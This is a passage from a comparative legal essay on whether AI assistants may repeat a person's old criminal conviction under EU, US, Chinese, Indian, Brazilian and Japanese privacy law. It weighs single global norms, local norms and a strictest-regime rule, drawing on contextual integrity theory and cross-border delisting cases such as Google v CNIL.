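India's 2019 bill exempted journalism that complied with a recognised code of ethics, a test similar to the one the EU's court adopted seven years later. The 2023 Act has no such exemption. The Supreme Court Observer's *Challenge to DPDP Act* covers a Supreme Court hearing in August 2026 at which the advocate Nisha Bhambhani argued that journalists would need a person's consent before publishing a report and might later have to erase it at that person's request. The Chief Justice replied that the court would have to work out a balance with privacy. Another judge, Joymalya Bagchi, pointed out that earlier Indian law had not given journalists a separate exemption either, only the freedom of speech that the constitution guarantees every citizen.

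The large publishers joined the dispute in October. Roy and Chatterjee report in *Ambani, Adani-linked media groups among petitioners challenging data protection law* that an association of 21 digital publishers, including *The Hindu* and NDTV, had challenged the Act. The court refused to suspend the law without hearing the government and set the next hearing for 17 November.

The Act also amended the Right to Information Act of 2005, under which citizens can request government records. Officials could previously withhold personal information if it was unrelated to public activity or if releasing it would unjustifiably invade someone's privacy, but they had to release it when a larger public interest required. Since November 2025, they can withhold any personal information. The advocate Prashant Bhushan told the court that this could include even pending charge sheets against public officials.

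The petitioners probably overstate the loss a little. Section 8(2) of the 2005 Act still lets an authority release exempt information when the public interest outweighs the harm. But it doesn't require release, and the official who decides may have their own reasons to refuse. The amendment matters for assistants too, because a fact that officials withhold may never appear in the newspaper articles an assistant reads.

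The Reporters' Collective, a group of investigative journalists that is also challenging the law, wants the amendment repealed, rather than an exception for journalists alone, so that any citizen can obtain information for a public purpose. A press exemption would help *The Hindu* but not a villager who wants to know, or asks an assistant to find out, why someone else received a ration card.

### Information that is already public

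The GDPR has no general exception for public information. In the Lexbase case, the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that putting public court documents online is processing of personal data. A company that repeats a published fact therefore needs its own legal ground. The ban on using sensitive data has an exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public", such as a politician's own account of her illness in an interview. This exception would not apply in the conviction case, because the newspaper, not the convicted person, made the conviction public, and because convictions come under a different article.

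American law starts from almost the opposite position. California's CCPA does not count government records as personal information, nor information that a company reasonably believes was lawfully made public by the person or by widely distributed media. It also excludes truthful, lawfully obtained information on matters of public concern.

Even without these exclusions, the First Amendment to the US Constitution would limit what a state could punish people for publishing. In *Cox Broadcasting v. Cohn* (1975), a Georgia television station had named a 17-year-old victim of rape and murder after a reporter read her name in the indictments at the courthouse. State law made it an offence to publish a rape victim's name, and her father sued. The Supreme Court held that a state may not penalise anyone for accurately publishing a name from court records open to the public.

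*Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989) went further, because the police had released the information by mistake. A sheriff's department left a report with a rape victim's full name in its pressroom, a trainee reporter copied it, and the newspaper printed it. A jury awarded the woman $100,000, but the Supreme Court overturned the award. It held that a state may punish a newspaper for publishing true information it obtained lawfully only through a law narrowly tailored to serve an interest "of the highest order". The court declined to say that true publications are always protected. Still, if this woman could not recover damages, someone whose old theft conviction is published has very little chance of doing so.

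China takes a middle course. Article 27 of the PIPL lets a company use lawfully public information "to a reasonable extent" unless the person "expressly refuses", according to the final draft quoted by the law firm Han Kun. The enacted article also requires consent if the use would have a major effect on the person's rights and interests. This rule is attractive for assistants because it depends partly on how an answer would affect the person.

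India's exclusion depends on who made the information public. Under Indian Kanoon's *Section 3(c) in The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023), the Act does not apply to personal data that the data subject has "made or caused to be made publicly available", or that someone else had a legal duty to publish. The statute's example is a blogger who posts her own personal data. The Act does not restrict what a company then does with such data.

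The Indian government has not been consistent about how far this exemption goes. According to the Law School Policy Review (2026), a minister told the upper house of parliament in August 2024 that scraping publicly available user data remained subject to the Act, including its consent and transparency requirements. That statement is hard to reconcile with the Act's text. The NALSAR Tech Law Forum, a law school publication, adds that the Act never defines what it means to "cause" data to become public. A person who commits a crime arguably causes the news report that follows, though it would be strange to read the Act as saying that they made their own conviction public.

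Brazil's LGPD covers publicly available data and requires companies to consider the purpose, good faith and public interest that justified making it available. Japan does not require consent to acquire a criminal record that a news organisation has published. This exception covers reading the article, but not passing on information that a company has stored in a searchable database.

### When published information gets old

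In 1998 the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed notices that Mario Costeja González's property would be auctioned to recover social security debts. More than a decade later, a Google search for his name still led to the notices. In *Google Spain* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice held that a search engine is responsible for its processing of personal data, separately from the websites it links to. The newspaper could leave its notices online, but a person can require a search engine to remove links from the results for their name if the information has become inadequate, irrelevant or excessive with time. The person's rights generally prevail over the public's interest in finding the page, unless a reason such as the person's role in public life justifies keeping the link.

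The court ruled on convictions in *GC and Others v CNIL* (2019), which is separate from *Google v CNIL*, the case on how far across the world a removal must reach. It held that the restrictions on sensitive data and convictions apply to search engines, but only once somebody asks for a link to be removed. The company then weighs factors such as the seriousness of the offence, the time that has passed and the person's public role. Even if it keeps the links, it must put results showing the person's current legal position first, for example by placing an acquittal on appeal above reports of the original conviction.

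Sometimes the newspaper has to change its archive as well. Belgian courts ordered the daily *Le Soir* to replace a driver's name with an X in the online version of an article about a fatal accident he caused in 1994. He had since obtained legal rehabilitation. In *Hurbain v Belgium* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that the order did not violate the paper's freedom of expression. If the newspaper in the conviction case received such an order, the assistant's training data might still contain the version with the name.

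In 2021 Brazil's Supreme Federal Court held that the constitution does not allow a general right to stop the publication of true, lawfully obtained facts merely because time has passed, though courts can still deal with abuses case by case. A television programme had reconstructed the 1958 murder of a young woman, Aída Curi, and her brothers sued the broadcaster for reviving the family's grief. Because the ruling concerned a broadcaster, it may leave room for orders like those in Europe that remove results from searches for a person's name. In 2022 Brazil's Superior Court of Justice upheld an order requiring search companies to stop showing old stories about alleged exam fraud to people who searched only for a prosecutor's name.

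In Japan, a person can have a legal interest in keeping a past conviction from being published. The Supreme Court recognised this in 1994, when it upheld damages of 500,000 yen for a man whose real name and conviction had appeared in a non-fiction book about twelve years after his trial. But in 2017 it ruled against a man who had paid a fine for a child prostitution offence and had asked Google to remove reports of his 2011 arrest. The court said that a search company must remove a result only if the person's privacy interest *clearly* outweighs the reasons for showing it. The factors include the nature of the facts, the harm, how far the information spreads, the person's social position and how circumstances have changed. The court did not mention a right to be forgotten.

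The same court dropped the word "clearly" in a 2022 case about tweets that quoted reports of a man's arrest for trespass ten years earlier. It applied an ordinary balancing test instead and ordered the tweets deleted.

California once had a rule of this kind. In 1971 the state's supreme court allowed a reformed truck hijacker to sue a magazine for naming him eleven years after his crime. The court abandoned the rule in *Gates v. Discovery Communications* (2004), after a documentary named a man convicted in connection with a 1988 murder. Relying on *Cox* and later cases, it held that he could not recover damages for the publication of facts from public court records, however old they were.

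### Whether an assistant's answer is journalism, search or neither

In Europe, how a company is classified makes a large practical difference to how it can handle information about criminal convictions. A newspaper can be exempt from the rules, and a search engine can wait until someone objects. A company that is neither needs legal authority before it answers a question about someone's convictions.

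The argument for treating an assistant's answers as journalism rests on *Satamedia*. Like an assistant, the Finnish text-message service in that case answered one customer's question about one named person, and the court did not think this ruled out journalism. A developer might add that its behaviour specification is a kind of editorial policy, since it sets out what the assistant should say about people and what it should leave out. There is also a good democratic argument, because an assistant that gathers public records about the mayor of a town whose newspaper has closed may be doing work that nobody else does.

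The 2026 ruling makes this much harder to sustain. No press council oversees a general-purpose assistant, and nobody checks its answers before the user reads them. *Google Spain* had already suggested that a search engine, unlike the newspaper it links to, does not process data for journalistic purposes. The user may have a better claim to the exception than the company. The Court of Justice of the European Union includes research for a story in journalistic purposes, even material the reporter decides not to use, so a reporter who asks an assistant about the conviction could qualify. The company probably could not rely on its users' journalism, because the court rejected the same argument for Lexbase, a database that journalists found useful but that was open to anyone who paid. A research tool sold only to newsrooms would be in a stronger position.

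Treating the answer as search seems more natural when the assistant searches the web and links to its sources. The reasons for regulating search engines apply at least as strongly to such an assistant. In *Google Spain*, the court worried that a search for a name produces a structured overview of someone's life, and an assistant writes that overview out in full. It would also be odd to hold a company to a stricter standard for summarising an article than for putting a link to it at the top of a page.

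But search engines get lenient treatment on the assumption that somebody else published the information and the search company only points to it. An assistant makes the statement itself, sometimes wrongly, and may combine several sources into a claim that none of them made. When it answers from its parameters alone, there is no page to link to and no link to remove. Google drew a similar distinction in its own defence in a copyright case before the EU's court, where it argued that chatbots generate new text and do not retrieve stored articles, Courthouse News reports. That may be a good answer to a publisher's complaint about copying, but it would weaken the case of a company that also wanted the privacy rules for search engines, which exist because those engines retrieve what others have written.

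When an assistant finds an article and links to it, the law should probably treat the finding as search, but the company should remain responsible for what the assistant writes about the article. An answer from the model's parameters is neither journalism nor search. The EU's highest court has not settled either point.

American courts face the separate question of whether an assistant's output counts as speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output was speech. Companies can reply that the First Amendment also protects people's right to receive information, whoever or whatever writes it. That argument seems strong for true statements taken from a newspaper.

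### The conviction case under six sets of rules

The table covers cases where each law applies to the company, the report is accurate, and the data subject has neither consented nor objected yet.

| Rules | May the assistant disclose the conviction? | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Probably not, unless national law authorises it | Whether the rules for search engines apply |
| United States | Yes | Whether background-check rules apply |
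| China | Possibly | What counts as reasonable use or a major effect |
| India | Probably yes until May 2027, probably not afterwards | What it means to "cause" data to become public |
| Brazil | Probably yes | Whether a court would see an abuse |
| Japan | Unclear | Which of the Supreme Court's tests applies |

Some EU countries have the law that Article 10 requires to authorise disclosure. Denmark lets private companies disclose information about offences without consent when public or private interests clearly outweigh the person's interest in secrecy. The user in this case has given no reason, so the company would find it very hard to show that any interest clearly outweighs secrecy. If a court applied the rules for search engines instead, the assistant could answer until the convicted person objected. The age of the conviction and the person's private life would then count heavily in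 favour of removal.

In the United States, the CCPA doesn't cover the newspaper report, and under *Gates* the report's age doesn't matter, at least in California. A mistake would put the company at greater legal risk. If the assistant attributed the conviction to another person with the same name, that person could try to sue for defamation. A tenant-screening product would also have to follow California's background-check rules.

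Under Chinese law, the answer depends on consequences that the assistant cannot see. It may be reasonable to tell a historian about the conviction, but telling a landlord could require consent because the person might lose a home. Chinese courts have also disagreed about companies that republish court judgments. In 2019 an appeal court in Suzhou held that a company had to take a judgment down once the person objected, whereas in 2021 a Beijing appeal court let another company keep one online. Both rulings came before the PIPL took effect. The PIPL's express right to refuse favours the Suzhou court's approach, but a single objection would not necessarily stop every assistant from finding the article.

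In India, the Act's main duties have not yet taken effect, and older case law favours disclosure. In *R. Rajagopal v. State of Tamil Nadu* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a person generally cannot claim privacy over matters in public records, including court records. From May 2027, the company will have no obvious legal ground for answering unless the exclusion for public data applies. The exclusion probably would not cover the newspaper's report, because the paper had no legal duty to publish it, but it might cover the court's judgment if the court had a duty to publish that. The assistant could then be free to repeat the conviction from the judgment but not from the newspaper.

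In Brazil the company can rely on legitimate interests, and under the 2021 ruling, repeating a true report is not unlawful merely because fifteen years have passed. The strongest argument against disclosure is Brazil's sentencing law, under which official certificates generally omit a conviction once the person has served the sentence, except for use in new criminal cases. A court could find it abusive for an assistant to tell every landlord about a conviction that the police would leave off a certificate, though none of the rulings above held this.

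Under Japanese law the assistant may read the article, since a news organisation published it. Whether the assistant may repeat the article's contents depends mainly on the Supreme Court's balancing tests. If courts treated the assistant as a search engine, the data subject would have to show that their privacy interest clearly outweighs the interest in keeping the information available, whereas if courts treated it like Twitter, the privacy interest would not have to clearly outweigh the other, only outweigh it. The passage of fifteen years and the person's private life would help their case under either test, but a court might still keep the information available if the offence was serious.

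The answers would differ much less if the person were standing for mayor. A person's public role is a factor in both the European and Japanese tests, and voters' interest in a candidate's record would also make the use easier to justify in China and Brazil. The result is similar for parliamentary and state elections in India, where candidates must disclose serious convictions in sworn statements. Election officials make these statements public, and the 2023 Act does not apply to information that the law requires someone to make public.

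## The arguments for one set of norms, local norms and the strictest norms

When a user asks about the old conviction, the six sets of rules in the table above conflict on whether the assistant should answer or refuse. There is a serious argument for each of the three policies a company could adopt, but each argument supports something narrower than the policy.

### Human rights and the single norm set

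The best argument for a single set of norms is that privacy is a human right, and human rights do not depend on where a person lives. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a UN treaty that more than 170 countries have joined, protects everyone against "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with their privacy, family, home or correspondence. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 16* (1988), an official interpretation of the article, extends this protection to interference by private individuals and companies.

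The treaty binds states, so a company does not break it by answering a question. But under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding text from 2011, companies should respect human rights wherever they operate. A company that accepts these principles has a reason to protect the data subject in the conviction case, wherever that person lives.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has a more detailed treaty on data protection, Convention 108. The treaty's 55 parties include Argentina, Mexico, Morocco and Senegal, according to *New challenges for data protection in a changing geopolitical landscape* (Council of Europe, 2026). The modernised version, *Convention 108 Plus* (Council of Europe, 2018), aims to protect every individual "whatever his or her nationality or residence". Article 6 allows the processing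 of data about convictions only with appropriate legal safeguards, and Article 11 allows some exceptions for freedom of expression. The modernised version needs 38 ratifications to take effect. Moldova's, in May 2026, was the 34th, according to *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (Council of Europe, 2026).

One argument for a single set of norms is that people in the same situation should get the same protection. Suppose two women served the same sentence for the same theft, and one now lives in Lyon and the other in Houston. If an assistant protects only the privacy of the woman in Lyon, the company that deploys it should be able to give the woman in Houston a reason. The lack of a legal requirement in the United States is a weak reason if privacy is her right as a person. A single set of norms is also more predictable. Neither woman has to work out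 which country's rules apply when a stranger asks the assistant about her, and a researcher can test the assistant without repeating the test for every country.

The usual objection to universal norms is that most of the people they govern will have had no say in writing them. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from an American technology think tank, makes this complaint about European law. It calls the worldwide spread of EU rules "regulatory imperialism" and argues that copying the GDPR has raised costs in poorer countries and made it harder for local firms to compete with Western ones. These effects on businesses are little help in deciding whose idea of privacy is right. But the objection that people had no say applies even more strongly to an assistant company, since the EU at least has an elected parliament.

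One reply is that the treaties set only a minimum. Article 13 of Convention 108+ lets countries give data subjects more protection, and the UN committee interprets "family" in Article 17 of the ICCPR as the society concerned understands it. This makes the human-rights argument easier to accept but less useful in the conviction case, because neither treaty specifies how many years must pass before a conviction becomes private again. Article 19 of the ICCPR also protects the user's right to seek and receive information "regardless of frontiers".

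A better reply is that the same norm can produce different answers in different places. An assistant could follow a rule against revealing traits that are likely to expose someone to violence or exclusion where they live. That rule would cover caste in Chennai and religion in Belfast without treating either as sensitive everywhere. But it would not resolve disagreements about values. Californian and European courts have reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether a person's interest in a fresh start can outweigh the interest in publishing an old crime, and knowing more about local conditions would not settle that disagreement.

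### Democratic authority and contextual integrity

Where countries disagree about values, there is a good case for letting each decide through its own institutions. Swedish voters can elect a parliament that changes the rules on publishing people's addresses, but they cannot vote out whoever writes an AI assistant's behaviour specification. People in different countries may also want different things. Jens Frankenreiter points out in *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022) that when a company applies one country's strict standard in a second country, both the company and its customers there may be worse off than under local rules.

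The theory of contextual integrity offers another argument for local norms. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Helen Nissenbaum (2019) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. On this theory, a patient who describes symptoms to a doctor loses no privacy, because that flow fits the norms of healthcare. The norms come from social contexts such as healthcare, education and friendship. They may be written or unwritten, and can vary over time and between cultures.

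Nissenbaum describes each flow by five parameters: the data subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information passes, such as consent, confidentiality, sale or a legal duty. The table applies the parameters to the conviction case, assuming the user is a landlord.

| Parameter | The newspaper report | The assistant's answer |
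|---|---|---|
| Data subject | A defendant | An applicant for a flat |
| Sender | A local newspaper | An AI assistant |
| Recipient | The newspaper's readers | One landlord |
| Type of information | The result of a recent trial | A fifteen-year-old conviction |
| Transmission principle | Publication as news | On request, with no reason given |

An assistant that discloses a conviction may change how that information flows, even if the conviction was public all along. A company might argue that nothing has changed, but Nissenbaum rejects a similar defence of putting paper court records online, because the records may be the same while other parameters differ. An analysis that leaves out a parameter can treat two very different flows as one. For example, "the assistant disclosed a conviction" omits whether the recipient was a landlord or a historian.

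The next step is to compare the flow with the established norm. If the flow fits, the analysis ends. It continues if the flow breaks the norm or if no norm covers it, a gap that Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, in *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, call a "lacuna". The evaluation then has three layers:

- who gains and who loses, and how much
- the effect on ethical and political values such as fairness, liberty and democracy
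- the effect on the purposes of the context itself

Patients who fear disclosure, for example, may lie to their doctors or avoid care, which endangers other people as well as themselves. But protecting health can also justify reporting an infectious disease against a patient's wishes.

Nissenbaum starts with a presumption in favour of the established norm, because it may reflect a compromise that a society has already reached between competing interests. A new flow of information can overcome this presumption if it does better in the evaluation. This partly supports following local norms, since different societies may have reached different compromises.

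For the landlord's question, the evaluation probably favours refusal. The applicant could lose a home, and the landlord may learn little about whether the applicant would pay the rent. One purpose of public trials is to let citizens watch the courts, and a private check on a tenant fifteen years later does little to serve that purpose. A historian studying how the same court sentenced people would have a much stronger claim. But the result depends on how much weight each consideration gets, and an American judge who thought open records important enough could go through the same three layers and decide for the landlord.

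The main danger of following local norms is that they can enable surveillance or protect the powerful. If a government required assistants to report users who ask about a banned religion and barred them from discussing ministers' property, an assistant that followed local law would inform on its users and conceal corruption from them. Elected parliaments can also pass self-serving laws. India's amendment to its Right to Information Act, for example, could hide official misconduct.

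Human rights law provides a partial reply. The UN Human Rights Committee holds that interference with privacy can be arbitrary even when a country's law permits it, because the law must be compatible with the treaty and the interference must be reasonable in the circumstances. Contextual integrity also allows criticism of established norms. Nissenbaum accepts that a norm may have survived only because it suits powerful people, and hopes that evaluating norms will expose "the tyranny of convention" in such cases.

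The replies are sound, but localization then requires someone to judge which local rules deserve respect. If the company makes that judgment, it is again overruling a country's institutions, though only in the worst cases. In practice, defensible localization needs a minimum standard that applies everywhere, and the human-rights argument for a single set of norms supports much the same minimum.

### Why statutes and surveys are poor substitutes for norms

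A company that localizes also has to find out what the local norms are. The obvious shortcuts are to read the statutes or survey the public, as researchers who test language models have often done. *Position: Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models* (Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, 2025) reviews nine studies that used Nissenbaum's theory to evaluate chatbots and agents or to build privacy protections for them. It checks whether each study treated privacy as appropriate information flow, judged flows by real privacy norms, specified all five parameters, and tested whether the norms were legitimate.

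Seven of the nine studies specified all five parameters, but only one, the benchmark CI-Bench, kept to the theory's definition of privacy. The others measured things such as leaks of "sensitive" data, compliance with a statute, or whether an agent shared more than its task required. According to Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, none of the nine judged flows by real norms or mentioned the procedure for testing a norm's legitimacy.

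Two of the studies, GoldCoin and PrivacyChecklist, checked models against legislation such as HIPAA, the American health privacy law. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu object that a flow of information can be legal and still violate privacy, as when someone photographs a stranger on a train. Other studies relied on survey respondents or small groups of annotators. But people's preferences can differ from what a context requires. Patients may dislike the American rule that doctors must report certain diseases, even though it serves public health.

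Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also criticise the experiments. A model's answer about an information flow can change when a researcher rewords the question or reorders the answer options. Several of the studies averaged repeated answers to an identical question, but none controlled for rewording or answer order. A model that seems to apply a norm may therefore just be picking the first option on the list.

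Shvartzshnaider and Duddu set a demanding standard, suggesting that academics, government representatives and industry professionals might have to deliberate to agree on norms. That would take years for one country, let alone for every country where an assistant operates, and a benchmark needs some set of correct answers in the meantime. They mainly object that researchers claim to measure contextual integrity when they measure something else, and they do not call the earlier work worthless. Their criticism is a useful warning for a company that localizes, because a model that passes a test based on HIPAA has shown that it can apply an American statute but may not know what patients in Lagos expect.

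### The choice of connecting factor

Even a company that knew every country's norms perfectly would have to decide which country's norms govern a question that crosses a border, and the arguments for localization do not settle this. The user's parliament has some authority over what people in its country may read, and the data subject's parliament has some authority over how to protect people in its own. In the conviction case, both parliaments can claim democratic support for opposite answers.

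Frankenreiter's *The Missing “California Effect” in Data Privacy Law*, an earlier draft of the 2022 article, explains that online products usually adapt to the user's location because technology has made that easy. But much data protection law also protects the person the data is about, who may not be the user, and the Californian and Brazilian statutes can apply wherever the user is.

If the user's location determines the norms, an assistant withholds the conviction of the woman in Lyon from her neighbours but reveals it to an ex-partner who has moved to Texas. It also protects the woman in Houston from users in France, who are probably the least likely to ask about her. If the data subject's location determines the norms, the assistant protects the woman in Lyon equally from all users and doesn't protect the woman in Houston at all.

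Localizing by data subject therefore fits the purpose of privacy law better, but it is much harder to do when the company has only a name. To find out where the right person lives, the assistant might have to search for an address, which would intrude on that person's privacy before the assistant had decided whether to answer. People also move, so if someone was convicted in Japan and now lives in Portugal, the company has to decide which country's norms to apply.

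The newspaper's location is easier to establish, and it has some support from contextual integrity, which judges a flow of information by the norms of the context it came from. But Nissenbaum warns against thinking of contexts as places, so her theory can't easily be used to choose a country. It also seems unfair for a person's protection to depend on which paper happened to cover the trial. The company's location is the simplest factor, but using it would apply a single set of norms, those of California or Beijing, to everyone in the world.

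A company could combine factors, for example by requiring an answer to satisfy the norms of both the user's country and the data subject's. This would apply the strictest-regime rule to the countries linked to the request.

### Legal safety and the Brussels effect

The strictest-regime rule is legally safer for a company because it does not have to establish exactly which law applies. The rule's mistakes are also easier to correct than those of a looser rule, since a user who gets no answer can look elsewhere, but once a landlord has been told about someone's conviction, the disclosure cannot be undone.

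Anu Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2012) sets out a well-known theory of why companies might adopt strict rules worldwide without any legal duty to do so. It argues that the EU can set global standards without negotiating with anyone, because companies find it worthwhile to follow EU rules in other markets too. The effect depends on five conditions, which Bradford explains in an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021). The regulator needs a large consumer market, the institutions to enforce its rules, and the political will to make them strict. It also has to regulate something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers rather than capital. Finally, the company's conduct has to be "non-divisible", meaning that running different versions in different markets is illegal, technically difficult or too expensive.

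In *Exporting Standards*, Bradford (2014) uses privacy as an example of how technical difficulty can lead a company to follow EU rules worldwide. Google could not easily separate its European data collection from the rest, she writes, so it had to adjust its worldwide operations. She adds that technology might later make such separation easier, and that companies are unlikely to extend EU rules worldwide where tailoring their practices to each market is cheap.

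Frankenreiter's evidence suggests that tailoring privacy protections by region was often cheap enough for companies to do it. He collected the privacy policies of 693 websites every week from November 2017 to October 2019, spanning the GDPR's start in May 2018. Google and Facebook had announced changes for users everywhere, but Frankenreiter found that only a small minority of American online services adopted GDPR-compliant policies for users worldwide. Most companies that changed their policies to comply limited at least some of the new protections to people in the EU. Privacy policies are an imperfect measure, since a company may not follow its own policy. Still, a company that complied everywhere would have had little reason to write a policy that denied Americans the new protections.

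AI assistants are partly divisible, because a company can vary instructions and output filters by country much more easily than it can train a separate model for each. The Brussels effect is therefore likely to be stronger for what goes into a model than for what the assistant tells a user about a stranger.

Companies also do not adopt rules just because they are the strictest. Bradford observes that technology companies do not apply China's stricter rules on online speech elsewhere, because they do not want customers to associate them with those values. A company that followed the GDPR worldwide for similar reasons would be choosing European norms because it or its customers found them respectable. That is closer to applying one set of norms everywhere than to following the strictest rules.

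Bradford also rejects the charge of regulatory imperialism, arguing that the EU's influence abroad is largely a by-product of building its own internal market. This is a fair defence of the EU's motives, but people in Nairobi or Lima still have no say in the rules. The European standard can also change. In *Privacy, AI and the need for a coherent global baseline*, written for the IAPP, the technology industry lobbyist Robert McGruer warned that the EU's proposed reforms could leave countries that had copied the GDPR with rules that no longer match the EU's.

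### A set model of the strictest-regime rule

The phrase "strictest regime" suggests that one legal system is stricter than the rest. Frankenreiter calls two standards "nested" when anything that complies with the stricter one also complies with the other, but not the reverse. The draft article uses imaginary widgets to illustrate the alternatives. If one country requires steel widgets and another bans round ones, a company can comply with both laws by making steel widgets that are not round, although neither country requires that combination. If one country requires steel and the other wood, no widget is legal in both.

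The same reasoning works for information flows. Let Pᵢ be the set of flows that legal system *i* permits, and Dᵢ the set of flows that it requires, such as giving people a copy of their own data on request. The strictest-regime rule permits only the flows that are in every Pᵢ, which is the intersection of those sets:

P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ

A company can obey all the systems at once only if every system permits all the flows that any of them requires. If one system forbids a flow that another requires, the company will break a law whether or not it carries out that flow. Otherwise, the company can comply by carrying out only the required flows, or by carrying out every flow that all the systems permit.

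The table shows three imaginary systems and five flows, and assumes that all three laws apply to each flow.

| Flow | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 | Strictest-regime rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a. Repeating an old conviction from a newspaper | Forbids | Permits | Permits | Forbids |
| b. Describing a private person's politics from public posts | Permits | Forbids | Permits | Forbids |
| c. Saying where someone goes running, from public exercise logs | Permits | Permits | Forbids | Forbids |
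| d. Reporting the property an official has declared | Permits | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| e. Giving a data subject a copy of their own data on request | Requires | Requires | Permits | Requires |

Each of the three systems permits four of the five flows: P₁ = {b, c, d, e}, P₂ = {a, c, d, e} and P₃ = {a, b, d, e}. None of these sets contains another, so no system is the strictest overall. A combined rule that permits only the flows allowed by all three leaves {d, e}, which makes it stricter than any of the individual laws. Real laws show a similar pattern. Japan lists criminal records as sensitive but not precise location, while California lists precise location but not criminal records.

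Adding a country can shrink the set of permitted flows or leave it unchanged, but it can't enlarge the set, because one country can't restore a flow that another forbids. System 1 alone permits four flows, Systems 1 and 2 together permit three, and all three systems together permit two. If a fourth system forbids reports about officials' property, only flow e remains.

The company can comply with all three systems in the table, because the only required flow, e, is in the intersection. Now suppose System 3 forbids companies to show people their data while the police are investigating them. When someone under investigation asks for a copy, Systems 1 and 2 require the company to provide it and System 3 forbids this. Flow e is no longer in the intersection, and no policy can satisfy all three laws, since even refusing the request breaks two of them. The company would have to break a law, persuade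 a court that one of the laws does not apply, or leave a market. The strictest-regime rule therefore keeps a company from violating prohibitions, but it does not protect the company when one law requires what another forbids.

### Lost access to information

The model also shows the main drawback of the strictest-regime rule. If an assistant must follow the strictest rule among all the countries where its company does business, each of those governments can veto what it tells users everywhere else. A government that wanted to hide its ministers' property could ban the subject at home, and the assistant would stop discussing it abroad. In a summary of his research written for ProMarket, Frankenreiter warns that the mechanism that might give Americans better privacy protection could also lead companies to censor speech.

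Some users would lose access to information that their own country had chosen to make public. Indian election law requires candidates to disclose serious convictions in a sworn public document. If one other country banned discussion of politicians' criminal records, an assistant that followed the strictest norms worldwide could not tell an Indian voter what a candidate had disclosed.

A defender of the rule can reply that the information is still available elsewhere. That is reasonable when the user can find it in a single newspaper article with a quick search. It is a weaker reply when the facts are scattered across hundreds of documents, or when the user relies on the assistant because they cannot read the sources' language. Refusals will also keep information from more people as more of them come to get it through assistants.

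A stronger reply is to narrow the rule so that the company counts only countries with a real link to the request and ignores laws that plainly violate human rights. The Indian voter could then learn about an Indian candidate, because no foreign country has a link to the question. But the company then has to decide which links count and which laws to ignore, so it loses much of the legal certainty that made the rule attractive.

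### The conviction case under the three policies

The table compares the policies by applying each one to the two women's cases. It assumes that European norms favour refusing and American norms favour disclosing, which simplifies the legal position. It also assumes that each woman is a private person, that the newspaper report is accurate, and that the user gives no reason for asking.

| Policy | A user in Houston asks about the woman in Lyon | A user in Lyon asks about the woman in Houston | A user in Houston asks about the woman in Houston |
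|---|---|---|---|
| Single norm set that favours openness | Disclose | Disclose | Disclose |
| Single norm set that favours privacy | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Localization by user | Disclose | Refuse | Disclose |
| Localization by data subject | Refuse | Disclose | Disclose |
| Strictest-regime rule, linked countries only | Refuse | Refuse | Disclose |
| Strictest-regime rule, every market | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

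A single set of norms treats the two women alike, but it doesn't settle how much an old conviction should matter. Contextual integrity can help decide that. A single norm could also distinguish between users, for example by allowing disclosure to a historian who explains the project, though the assistant usually couldn't verify the explanation.

Under localization, following the user's location and following the data subject's location lead to opposite results whenever the two people are on different sides of the Atlantic. The company is also not entirely free to choose between the two locations. If it localizes by data subject, the assistant tells the user in Lyon about the woman in Houston, even though the GDPR may protect her. If it localizes by user, the assistant tells the user in Houston about the woman in Lyon, who would have good reason to feel that her own country's law had not protected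 her.

If the assistant follows the strictest norms among the countries linked to a request, it protects both women from questions asked across the border and still applies American norms to a purely American question. This is probably the safest policy legally for the requests in the table, as long as no linked country requires the disclosure.

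## What courts and regulators have ordered, and how far the orders reach

The best-known ruling on whether one region's privacy norms can govern the whole internet is *Google v CNIL* (2019). Under the earlier *Google Spain* ruling, people can ask Google to remove certain links from the results for their name. In 2015 France's data protection authority, the CNIL, told Google that when it removed such a link, it had to do so on every version of its search engine worldwide. Google removed links only from its European versions, and offered to hide them from anyone whose internet address was in the requester's country, whichever version they used. The CNIL found this insufficient and fined Google €100,000.

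The EU's Court of Justice held that EU law does not require worldwide removal. The court reasoned that many countries have no such right or balance it differently against access to information, and that EU lawmakers had not chosen to extend their own balance beyond the EU. Google must remove the link from its versions for every member state, and must prevent users in the EU from reaching it through a search for the name, or at least seriously discourage them. EU law does not forbid worldwide removal either, so a national authority or court may still order it after weighing privacy against access to information under its own standards. In 2020 France's highest administrative court annulled the fine, because no French statute authorised a worldwide order and the CNIL had not done that weighing.

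This default is a form of localization by user. If courts treated an assistant as a search engine, the woman in Lyon could have her old conviction withheld from users across the EU, but not from her ex-partner in Texas.

Canada's Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Google v Equustek* (2017), which concerned trade secrets, not privacy. Equustek, a technology company in British Columbia, accused a distributor, Datalink, of relabelling its products and copying its designs. Datalink ignored court orders, left the province and kept selling online. Google removed more than 300 of Datalink's pages from google.ca, but Datalink moved the material to new pages, and most of its customers were outside Canada. The Supreme Court upheld a temporary order for Google to remove Datalink's websites from its search results worldwide, because an order limited to Canada would not have stopped the harm.

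The court told Google that it could ask for changes if the order made it break another country's law. Google then persuaded a federal court in California to declare the order unenforceable in the United States. The court in British Columbia refused to change the order because American law permitted Google to list the websites but did not require it to, so there was no conflict under the set model above. A worldwide ban on disclosing a conviction could survive for the same reason, since few laws would require an assistant to reveal one. The Canadian judges had an easier case, though, because hardly any country claims an interest in helping people sell stolen designs, while many protect the publication of true facts about crimes.

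### The main actions against AI companies

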